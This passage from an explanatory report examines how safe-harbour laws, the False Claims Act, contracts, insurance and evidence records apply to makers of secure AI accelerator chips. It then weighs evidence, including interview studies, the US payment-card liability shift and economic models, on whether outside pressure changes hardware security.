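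| Iowa, 2023 | Defence similar to Ohio's | The programme must cost at least as much as the maximum probable loss |
| Oklahoma, 2023 | Defence for hospitals, with protection for other organisations from 2026 | The hospital's programme must reasonably conform to a recognised framework |
| Tennessee, 2024 | No liability in class actions, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | No security programme needed |
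| Texas, 2025 | No exemplary damages, which punish the defendant | Fewer than 250 employees |

Iowa's condition is odd because it requires a company to spend more on its security programme than it could expect to save, which negligence law does not require. In an example from Quinn Emanuel's *New State-Level Safe Harbor Statutes Attempt to Curb Data Breach Litigation Risks* (2025), a company that expects $5 million in probable losses has to spend at least $5 million on its programme. No programme removes all of the risk, so the expected savings would be less than $5 million.

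Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Cybersecurity Program* (2025) requires less of smaller companies. Those with fewer than 20 employees need simplified measures such as password rules and staff training, while those with 100 or more must conform to a full framework. The law does not affect ordinary damages. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Provides Small Businesses with Limited Immunity for Some Data Breaches* calls it the weakest safe harbour so far, although the firm writes from the defendants' perspective. Legislators in Florida and West Virginia also passed safe harbour bills in 2024, but their governors vetoed them.

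#### Whether a chip maker could use them

Suppose an attacker breaks the example accelerator's memory encryption and copies patient records from a hospital group in Ohio. If the patients sue, the hospital group may be able to use the safe harbour, but the chip's maker probably can't, because Ohio's definition of a data breach covers only information "owned by or licensed to" the business claiming the defence. The maker neither owns the records nor holds a licence to them.

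Certification would not solve this problem. The frameworks listed in Ohio's law describe how an organisation should run its security, and they include neither Common Criteria nor PSA Certified. The law would also have no effect on a dispute over the AI developer's stolen model, because the model is not personal information.

The Texas list ends with "other similar frameworks or standards", so a maker there could argue that Common Criteria counts. But the law covers only businesses with fewer than 250 employees, and a company with $1.5 billion in annual sales probably has more. The small supplier of the root-of-trust chiplet might qualify by size, though it would still need to own or license sensitive personal data. Even then, the law would protect it only from exemplary damages. A chip maker would use these laws mainly when thieves steal the records of its own employees or customers.

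A safe harbour for technology makers would need a different law. DFRLab describes one proposal, endorsed in the 2023 US National Cybersecurity Strategy, in which a software maker that proves it followed set standards would be protected from tort claims. The law would then expect no more than those standards require. Of the 123 writings in DFRLab's review, 34 favoured building secure development standards into a liability system in some form.

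A safe harbour for certified products would give makers certainty, and it would give those whose customers don't insist on certification a new reason to get it. But it would also bring back the problem in *The T.J. Hooper*, because an industry that helps to write its own standard could meet that standard and do nothing more. It would also have protected the makers of products with the EUCLEAK flaw, which went undetected in about 80 strict evaluations. Under a better rule, a certificate would create a presumption of care that a victim could rebut, for example by showing that the maker knew of the flaw.

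#### What the courts have done

The Ohio law is eight years old, but courts have said very little about it. Counsel Stack, a legal database, lists only two related cases beside the text of Ohio Revised Code's *Safe harbor requirements* (2018), and one is the CBIZ case. The negligence claim survived there, but that is weak evidence of how strong the safe harbour is, because a defendant normally has to prove such a defence with facts at a later stage.

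In the other case, players sued the Ohio Lottery Commission after hackers broke into its systems in December 2023. They argued that a law offering a defence to careful organisations must imply a duty to be careful. The Ohio Court of Claims rejected this argument in *Gales v. Ohio Lottery Comm* (2025), pointing out that the law expressly creates no right to sue. Tort claims are harder to bring against state agencies like the Commission, so the decision may not fully apply to private companies.

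Ohio's legislature expected the law to discourage some lawsuits and shorten others. There seems to be no published study of whether it did, or of whether companies in safe-harbour states suffer fewer breaches. Such a study would be difficult, because the companies most likely to adopt a framework may already have been the most careful.

### When a security claim is false

A certificate or a statement of conformity can become evidence against the company that relies on it. Under the False Claims Act, the US government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each false claim, from companies that knowingly make false claims for payment. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth.

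Illumina, which makes machines that read DNA, agreed to pay $9.8 million in July 2025. According to the Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, it sold machines with vulnerable software to federal agencies from February 2016 to September 2023. The government alleged four failures:

- Illumina did not build security into the software's design, development, installation and later monitoring.
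- It did not give its product-security staff and systems enough support.
- It did not adequately correct design features that created vulnerabilities.
- It falsely stated that the software met cybersecurity standards, including ISO and NIST standards.

None of these allegations depends on anyone having broken into a machine. That is a great advantage over the suits against Intel, in which buyers whose computers had not been attacked recovered nothing. The case began with a lawsuit by Erica Lenore, a former Illumina director, who received $1.9 million, or about 19% of the settlement. No court decided whether the allegations were true. SC Media's *Illumina to pay $9.8M to resolve alleged cyber faults* reports that Illumina denied them and said it had settled to avoid further expense and uncertainty.

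A chip maker could make the same mistake that Illumina made with its laboratory instruments. Suppose the maker of the example accelerator sells 1,000 chips to federal agencies for $30 million and tells them that its FIPS certificate covers the encrypted memory, when it covers only the root of trust. If a court valued the missing assurance at $1,000 a chip, the government's loss would be $1 million and the maker would owe three times that, $3 million, before penalties. If the court decided that the chips were worthless to the agencies because they may not use unvalidated encryption for sensitive data, the maker would owe up to $90 million.

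Selling through a server builder might not protect the maker, because the Act also applies to a company that causes someone else to make a false claim. The maker should therefore have an engineer check every public statement about a certificate against the certificate's boundary, version and current status. A true statement can become false if the certification body suspends the certificate or the maker ships new firmware.

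### Contracts, indemnities and insurance

A buyer can avoid much of the argument about reasonable care by making the certificate a term of the contract, but the wording has to be specific. In *Gales*, players argued that the lottery's assurance in its privacy policy that it took the integrity of their information "very seriously" amounted to a contract. The Ohio Court of Claims held that such "general and aspirational" policies create no enforceable promise. Estonia, by contrast, got money from Gemalto by relying on a precise term about where the supplier would generate keys.

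For the example accelerator, a cloud company could require the maker to hold a named certificate that covers the memory encryption at AVA_VAN level 3, and to give notice within two days if the certification body suspends it. The contract should also state what the maker owes if it breaks either promise. Otherwise, the usual limits on damages may leave the cloud company with only a replacement chip.

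Indemnities need similar care. A maker might agree to cover a customer's losses only while the chip runs certified firmware. In the earlier example with one re-evaluation a year, a customer who always installed the newest firmware had a certified version for only five months. The indemnity would not cover losses in the other seven months, because the customer had installed security patches promptly. The customer should ask for cover on every firmware version that the maker supports.

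Insurers rely heavily on applicants' descriptions of their own security, and a company that gives a wrong answer can lose its cover. In 2022 Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers alleged that the company had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy before the court ruled. The case shows that an insurer may check the answers only after an attack.

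That case concerned a company's own network. There is little public evidence that insurers charge a chip maker less for having a Common Criteria certificate, or that they read the Security Target. A maker should also check whether its cyber policy covers customers' claims over a faulty product, since many mainly cover attacks on the policyholder's own systems.

### The evidence file

The maker of the example accelerator should compile its evidence of reasonable care while it designs the chip, because a judge or jury will trust a dated record more than an explanation written after the attack. The allegations against Illumina suggest that this evidence should include staffing records and a list of the maker's public claims, along with the usual engineering documents.

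| Item | Question it answers | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Which attackers did the maker plan for, and which did it exclude? | It excludes data-centre staff, but advertisements promise protection from them |
| Design reviews | Did competent people challenge the design before it was final? | A reviewer raised a problem and nobody recorded an answer |
| Test reports | How hard was the chip to attack, and what did the maker fix? | The tests used a different chip revision |
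| Certificate and Security Target | Did an independent laboratory agree, and about which parts? | The part that failed was outside the boundary |
| Component list | Whose part failed, and which other products contain it? | It leaves out the versions of cryptographic libraries |
| Patch log | When did the maker learn of the flaw, and how fast did it act? | Months pass with no explanation |
| Decisions not to add a feature | Why did the maker leave out a precaution? | Nobody looked at the decision again after attacks improved |
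| Staffing and budget records | Could the security team do its job? | Managers repeatedly refused requests for testers |
| Public claims | What did the maker promise, and who checked it? | A sales page describes the whole chip as certified |

The record of a rejected feature is the most delicate item. Suppose the maker decides in 2027 against the voltage sensor because it would slow the chip by 0.5%. The sensor and the slowdown would cost $8.5 million a year and save an expected $3 million. In 2028 a laboratory publishes a cheaper version of the attack, and the maker's engineers now estimate that the sensor would cut the chance of a $200 million theft by 5 percentage points instead of 1.5.

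new expected saving = 5% × $200 million = $10 million

If a cloud company later sues under a contract that requires reasonable care, the 2027 record is good evidence of that care for the chips sold that year. It would not justify leaving the sensor out of a new design in 2029, when the sensor's expected saving exceeds its cost. The record should therefore list the events that would reopen the decision, such as a published attack that costs less than a set amount.

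A candid record can show that a company knew about a weakness, so some companies may want to write less down. That is a real risk, particularly in product liability, where the maker's good reasons may not count. But keeping few records is also risky. Under the EU Directive, a product is presumed defective when its maker fails to disclose evidence. In the US, the other side can demand internal emails and question the engineers under oath, and a former employee may already have copies. If those emails include an engineer's complaint about being ignored, the company will find it easier to defend its decision if it recorded its reasons.

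The maker also needs a contractual right to its suppliers' evidence. If a broken root of trust came from the $50 chiplet, the most important test reports are in the supplier's files, and the supplier may be the maker's opponent in the dispute. The purchase contract could require the supplier to deposit those reports with a neutral third party, who would release them if a claim arises.

The Directive sets a ten-year limit on claims, so a maker that sells the last unit of the example accelerator in 2029 should keep the file until at least 2039. Most of the engineers will have left by then, so each record should make sense to someone who never worked on the chip.

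## Judging whether the pressure changes what firms build

A chipmaker can collect certificates and keep careful records without building a more secure chip. To find out whether outside pressure changes the hardware itself, researchers have mostly interviewed the people who design and buy it. A change in the rules for US payment cards is also close to an experiment.

### What decision-makers say

*Drivers and barriers for secure hardware adoption across ecosystem stakeholders* (Tomlinson, Parkin and Shaikh, 2022) is based on 23 interviews with 25 senior people, conducted between April and July 2021. Eleven worked in chip design and manufacturing, four for companies that assemble parts into larger systems, and six in consulting, evaluation or certification. The other four represented users.

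All of them gave compliance, standards or regulation as a reason to adopt secure hardware, and some thought it was the only reason that mattered. A participant from the design and manufacturing group said you could almost trace sales of hardware security modules, which are separate devices for storing keys, from the dates new rules came in. That pattern would be strong evidence, but the study has no sales figures to test the claim.

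Others disagreed that only compliance mattered. One pointed out that companies also want to protect their reputation, revenue and designs. Another thought shoppers had shown they didn't care about security, because the most popular connected devices on Amazon were the cheapest and least secure.

One user representative saw regulation as the main push for better security in critical infrastructure, but thought the rules were too general to lead a company to choose hardware over software. A company can often satisfy a general rule with a software patch, which is cheaper than new hardware.

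Buyers may not use a chip's security features. An integrator said that many Arm-based chips contain a trusted area that developers hardly use, partly because they don't understand how to program it. Counting features on specification sheets would therefore overstate what the pressure has achieved.

This sample can show which reasons people in the industry give, but not how common each reason is. Tomlinson and colleagues recruited through two trade associations, and most participants were in the UK, with experience mainly in cars and electronics. Many talked about what other companies do. Their agreement on compliance is still informative because none of the eleven core questions mentioned regulation, although the interviewers encouraged people to discuss governance. Nobody checked the participants' opinions about companies' decisions against what the companies built.

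A second British study from the same months reached similar conclusions. For *Regulation, Policy and Cybersecurity* (2021), Benson, Furnell and colleagues interviewed experts from the car industry and held a workshop on financial technology. The workshop participants said companies buy hardware that is "good enough" to meet the minimum, and that rules with fines had worked best. They knew of few rules that covered only hardware. The same research programme, Discribe, funded both studies, so they are not fully independent.

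Benson and colleagues also give examples of what makes a requirement spread. The UK Ministry of Defence was one of the first organisations to insist on the ISO 9000 quality standards. Its suppliers objected but complied because they wanted the contracts, then required the same of their own suppliers. The VIPER microprocessor of 1987, which its promoters described as the first commercial design with a proof of correctness, failed because too few customers wanted it.

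Government purchasing does not always have this effect. The UK requires a basic security certificate, Cyber Essentials, for some contracts, but after seven years only 14% of British businesses had heard of it. The effect probably depends on how much of a supplier's income comes from the buyer. Microsoft had more leverage when it required a TPM for Windows 11, because few makers of ordinary PCs can do without Windows.

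### The US payment-card liability shift

The chip in a payment card creates a new code for each purchase, so a thief who copies the data cannot easily make a working duplicate. The magnetic stripe has no such protection. Many countries adopted chip cards in the 2000s, often because of government initiatives or mandates, but the United States had barely started by 2015.

Visa, Mastercard and the other US card networks used liability instead of a mandate. Until October 2015, the bank that issued a card generally paid for in-person fraud. *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018) explains how the networks changed this rule for counterfeit cards.

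| | Shop can read chips | Shop cannot read chips |
|---|---|---|
| **Card has a chip** | Bank pays | Shop pays |
| **Card has no chip** | Bank pays | Bank pays |

Once a bank had issued chip cards, a shop could avoid the loss only by installing a chip reader. In the first year, on in-person purchases without a PIN, shops lost more than $900 per $1 million of sales made with the magnetic stripe and about $2 per $1 million of sales made with the chip.

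Chip cards spread quickly in the US. According to PYMNTS, Visa's count of merchant locations that accepted them rose from 392,000 at the start of the migration to more than 3.5 million, or about 75% of US storefronts. Monthly chip payments on Visa cards rose from $4.8 billion in September 2015 to $84 billion in June 2019 (Visa, 2019).

The effect on fraud is harder to judge. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) reports on a survey of the card networks for the Federal Reserve.

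| US credit and debit cards | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip share of in-person payments, by value | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| In-person fraud | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Remote fraud, mostly online or by phone | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| Fraud per $10,000 of all card payments | $13.55 | $13.46 |

In-person fraud fell by $0.77 billion, while remote fraud rose by $1.17 billion. If criminals moved online because of the chips, the liability shift mainly changed where they stole. American Banker's *Common knowledge was wrong* reports that merchants and card networks disagree about whether the chips caused the move, and notes that fraud seemed to be moving online before chip cards became common. Growth in online shopping doesn't fully explain the rise, because remote fraud also rose as a share of remote payments.

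Later figures for debit cards are mixed. In a Kansas City Fed briefing, Fumiko Hayashi reports that counterfeit fraud on networks that traditionally check a PIN rose from $3.20 per $10,000 of in-person payments in 2015 to $4.40 in 2017, then fell to $1.70 in 2021. On networks that traditionally relied on a signature, such as Visa and Mastercard, it fell from $9.00 to $6.60 and then rose to $9.10 over the same years. Yet by 2022 nearly 90% of in-person debit payments used the chip. In France and Australia, the counterfeit fraud rate was about $0.10 in 2021.

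One possible reason is that US cards kept the magnetic stripe. A criminal can copy the stripe onto a card with a deliberately damaged chip, and the terminal may then accept the stripe instead. An AI chip with strong new protection could have the same weakness if it still supports an older, less secure mode.

Visa (2018) advertised a much better result, an 82% fall in counterfeit fraud, but only at merchants that had installed chip readers. That figure excludes the merchants without them, where counterfeiters would have gone next. Some fraud may have moved to petrol stations, which had until 2020 to switch. Hayashi and colleagues found that banks were charging more fraud losses back to the stations before the new rule applied to them, and suspected that criminals were exploiting the magnetic stripe while they still could.

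The US move to chip cards is good evidence that liability can get companies to install a security feature, but weaker evidence that it reduces total losses. It wasn't a true experiment, because the whole country changed at once and the card networks had announced the deadline years earlier. But the technology had existed for more than a decade, and hardly any US payments used it until shops had to pay for going without it. It is less clear whether liability worked better than a mandate would have. The UK went from its first chip cards to nearly complete adoption in about four years, while the US took seven to reach nearly 90%.

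The shift also hurt some shops that had done what the networks wanted. A new terminal needed certification before it could process chip payments, and many small and medium-sized merchants were still waiting when the deadline passed, so they remained liable until they were certified. Visa later stopped banks from charging back counterfeit purchases under $25 and limited the number of chargebacks per account. A shortage of notified bodies under the CRA could put small chip makers in a similar position in December 2027.

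### Why cards are an easier case than AI chips

A bank knows the exact value of each fraudulent purchase, but an AI developer would struggle to put a price on a stolen model, even if it noticed the theft.

A few card networks also wrote the rules for nearly everyone involved, and they could take the money back from a shop automatically, without a lawsuit or an argument about reasonable care. No organisation can move losses between an AI developer and a chip maker in that way.

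Finally, everyone in the card industry knew which measure the rule was meant to promote, and it was easy to see whether a shop had adopted it. No equally simple test exists for a chip's resistance to fault injection.

Large cloud companies could copy part of the arrangement in their contracts. The chipmaker might pay for a theft if the chip lacked attestation, and the cloud company might pay if it had left the chip's attestation switched off. That would give both a reason to act. These terms would work only for thefts that somebody notices, and they would work best for features that are simply present or absent.

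### What economic models predict

*Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?* (August and Tunca, 2011) compares three policies in a mathematical model of a software maker and its customers. The first makes the software maker pay for customers' losses, the second makes it pay their costs of installing patches, and the third makes it meet a government standard for investment in security. The best policy depends largely on how often zero-day attacks occur, meaning attacks made before a patch exists.

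| | Zero-day attacks are rare | Zero-day attacks are common |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for losses | Can raise investment and overall welfare | Does not help |
| Liability for patching costs | Full liability can be best for some products | Partial liability works best if patching is fairly cheap |
| Government standard | Can be better than either kind of liability | Less effective than partial patch liability if patching is fairly cheap |

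Liability for losses can raise investment in defences. In the earlier example, a $1,500 defence prevents $3,000 of losses, so a maker that had to pay for all of those losses would build it. But if the defence stopped only a tenth of the attacks, it would save $300, and the maker would leave it out.

*A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, August's short account of the model, explains that a maker liable for losses tends to set prices that reduce the number of users, which is another way to limit its payments. Some customers who would have benefited go without the product, so welfare can fall even when the maker also invests more in security.

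Liability for patching costs would be unusual for chips but may suit them. If a fix for a flaw slowed the example accelerator by 5%, it would cost buyers about $1,500 a chip, or $75 million for one year's sales. A maker required to refund half would owe $37.5 million. If it saw a 10% chance of such a flaw, it would have reason to spend up to $3.75 million on preventing it. Under current US law, the maker would probably owe nothing, as the Intel cases show.

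The model applies imperfectly to hardware. It assumes that customers who fail to patch put other customers at risk, which is true of software that spreads infections but less true of an accelerator in a locked data centre. A flaw in the circuits may also be impossible to patch.

A standard can make security worse. Lee, Geng and Raghunathan (2016), in *Mandatory Standards and Organizational Information Security*, model a company with two security controls, only one of which the standard covers. They show that a stricter standard does not always make the company more secure.

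Suppose the maker of the example accelerator has a fixed $600 per chip for security and spends half on secure boot and half on memory encryption. An attacker has a 2% chance of getting in by each route, or about 4% in total. A new standard for secure boot forces the maker to spend $450 there, which lowers that risk to 1%. That leaves $150 for memory encryption, where the risk rises to 5%. The chip complies with the standard, but the total risk has risen to about 6%.

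The danger is greater when compliance also protects the company from claims, because the company then has less reason to spend money on security measures the standard leaves out. Lee and colleagues find that security is better when the company bears a larger share of the damage. This is an argument against giving companies complete immunity when their chips are certified, and for using standards and liability together.

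Hastings, Piersma and Sethumadhavan (2022), in *COMMAND*, propose a standard that would require every maker to devote a set share of resources, such as 10% of a product's speed or design budget, to security. Each maker would choose its own security features instead of following a fixed list. No maker would then lose sales by being the first to accept a slower, safer design. Software on the device would estimate how much the security features slow it down and report the figure to the regulator. In tests on two software defences, the estimates had an average error below 1%.

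Hastings and colleagues simulated attackers and potential victims under many different conditions to see whether such a rule would help. With no required spending, the victims lost nothing in about 65% of cases. When they had to spend 10% of their assets on security, they lost nothing more in about 73%. Read another way, in 65% of cases everyone gave up 10% of their assets to prevent attacks that would not have happened. Hastings and colleagues argue that the real world resembles the other 35%, but the simulation cannot show this because it gives every combination of conditions equal weight. The simulated victims also pay for their own security, whereas the proposed rule would apply to makers.

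The larger weakness is that the rule measures effort rather than how well the defence works. A maker could give up 10% of a chip's speed for a badly designed defence and still comply, whereas a testing laboratory would at least try to break the defence.

### What compliance costs, and who can afford it

Most public figures on what compliance costs chip makers come from people in the industry. For example, the Infineon executive estimates that buyers of $2 and $3 devices will accept security costs of about 5%. Infineon sells security features, so he has no obvious reason to understate what customers will pay, but he gives no data.

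Scott Best of Rambus told Semiconductor Engineering that only a large organisation can afford five to ten people to follow the standards, attend the meetings and keep its products compliant. He said Rambus can pay for such a team, but some of its smaller competitors cannot. If each person costs $200,000 a year, the team costs $1–2 million a year, or about 0.1% of the example accelerator's $1.5 billion in annual sales. The supplier of the accelerator's $50 root-of-trust chiplet earns $2.5 million a year from the accelerator's maker, and the same team could cost 40–80% of that income.

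A small supplier can hire a consultant instead of keeping a full-time team for one product. Still, fixed costs favour large companies. If the rules drive small suppliers of security components out of business, a single flaw could affect even more accelerators.

Small companies may also learn about the CRA late. *Effects of the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) on Industrial Equipment Manufacturing Companies* (Risto, Sethi and Katara, 2025) cites a survey in which 12.3% of small and medium-sized companies had heard of the CRA, compared with 83.5% of very large ones.

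They also surveyed 12 companies in the summer of 2024. Seven made equipment such as cranes and lifts, and five were consultancies or partners that supplied software and services to them. The companies mainly had trouble with organisational work, which included assigning responsibilities, hiring security experts and preparing to report attacks within 24 hours. They did not report difficulty with technical controls such as protecting private keys. The sample is small and mostly from northern Europe, and Risto and colleagues work for KONE, a lift maker that has to comply with the CRA. Still, the survey suggests that much of the early spending on the CRA will go to staff and procedures, which may improve a product without changing its circuits.

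A firm's experience with earlier rules affects how much work new ones require. Andy Heinig of the Fraunhofer research institute told Semiconductor Engineering that car makers already have suitable quality procedures and will need little extra effort, while companies that make simple wireless chips for consumers are "really in trouble". He recalled that the car industry took three or four years to work out what its own safety standard required.

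A rule can also benefit products it does not cover. Erik Wood of Infineon said that engineers who design data-centre security for CNSA 2.0 share offices with those who work on thermostats and wearables, and that the requirements reach these smaller devices after a year or two. If he is right, counting only the products a rule covers will understate its effect.

### What has driven security on AI chips

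Neither British study focused on data-centre accelerators, and the economic models describe software makers and companies in general. For AI chips, the best available evidence is the order of events, which can rule out some explanations but cannot show why a maker acted.

Liability is unlikely to explain the protections that leading chips already have. NVIDIA's H100 was in a laboratory for FIPS testing in February 2024, before the EU had adopted either its new Product Liability Directive or the CRA. In the United States, buyers had mostly lost their cases over processor flaws. Designers of newer chips may have had the EU laws in mind, but nobody outside the companies can tell.

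Demand from cloud companies and their customers fits the timing better. Google and Microsoft helped start Caliptra in 2022 and S.A.F.E. in 2023, when no law required either. Cloud companies can also sell confidential computing to customers, such as hospitals, that would otherwise keep sensitive data on their own machines. Regulation may still be part of the cause, since a hospital's caution may come from data protection law. One participant in the Tomlinson study expected privacy law to push car makers towards secure hardware.

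Government purchasing has probably changed some circuits, such as those for ML-DSA in Caliptra's second version. Makers might have added them anyway to prepare for quantum computers, but the NSA's timetable set a deadline. Export policy has so far had more effect on software, such as NVIDIA's tracking program, than on circuits.

Outside pressure has done least to make firms protect chips against physical attacks. Intel still treats these attacks as out of scope, even after *TEE.fail*. This would make sense if chip makers mostly build what their direct customers ask for, since those customers can lock their data centres and so have less need for chips that resist physical attacks.

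The CRA could provide better evidence because it probably does not cover accelerators that cloud companies design for their own data centres. Researchers could compare changes in those chips with changes in chips that companies sell to others. The comparison would be imperfect, because cloud companies and chip sellers have different reasons to protect their chips.

Low-cost AI chips offer another test, because microcontroller makers can avoid the CRA's Class II by aiming for a lower AVA_VAN level. If many of them drop from level 2 to level 1 after the Class I standard is available, the rule will have weakened security in some of the chips it was meant to improve.
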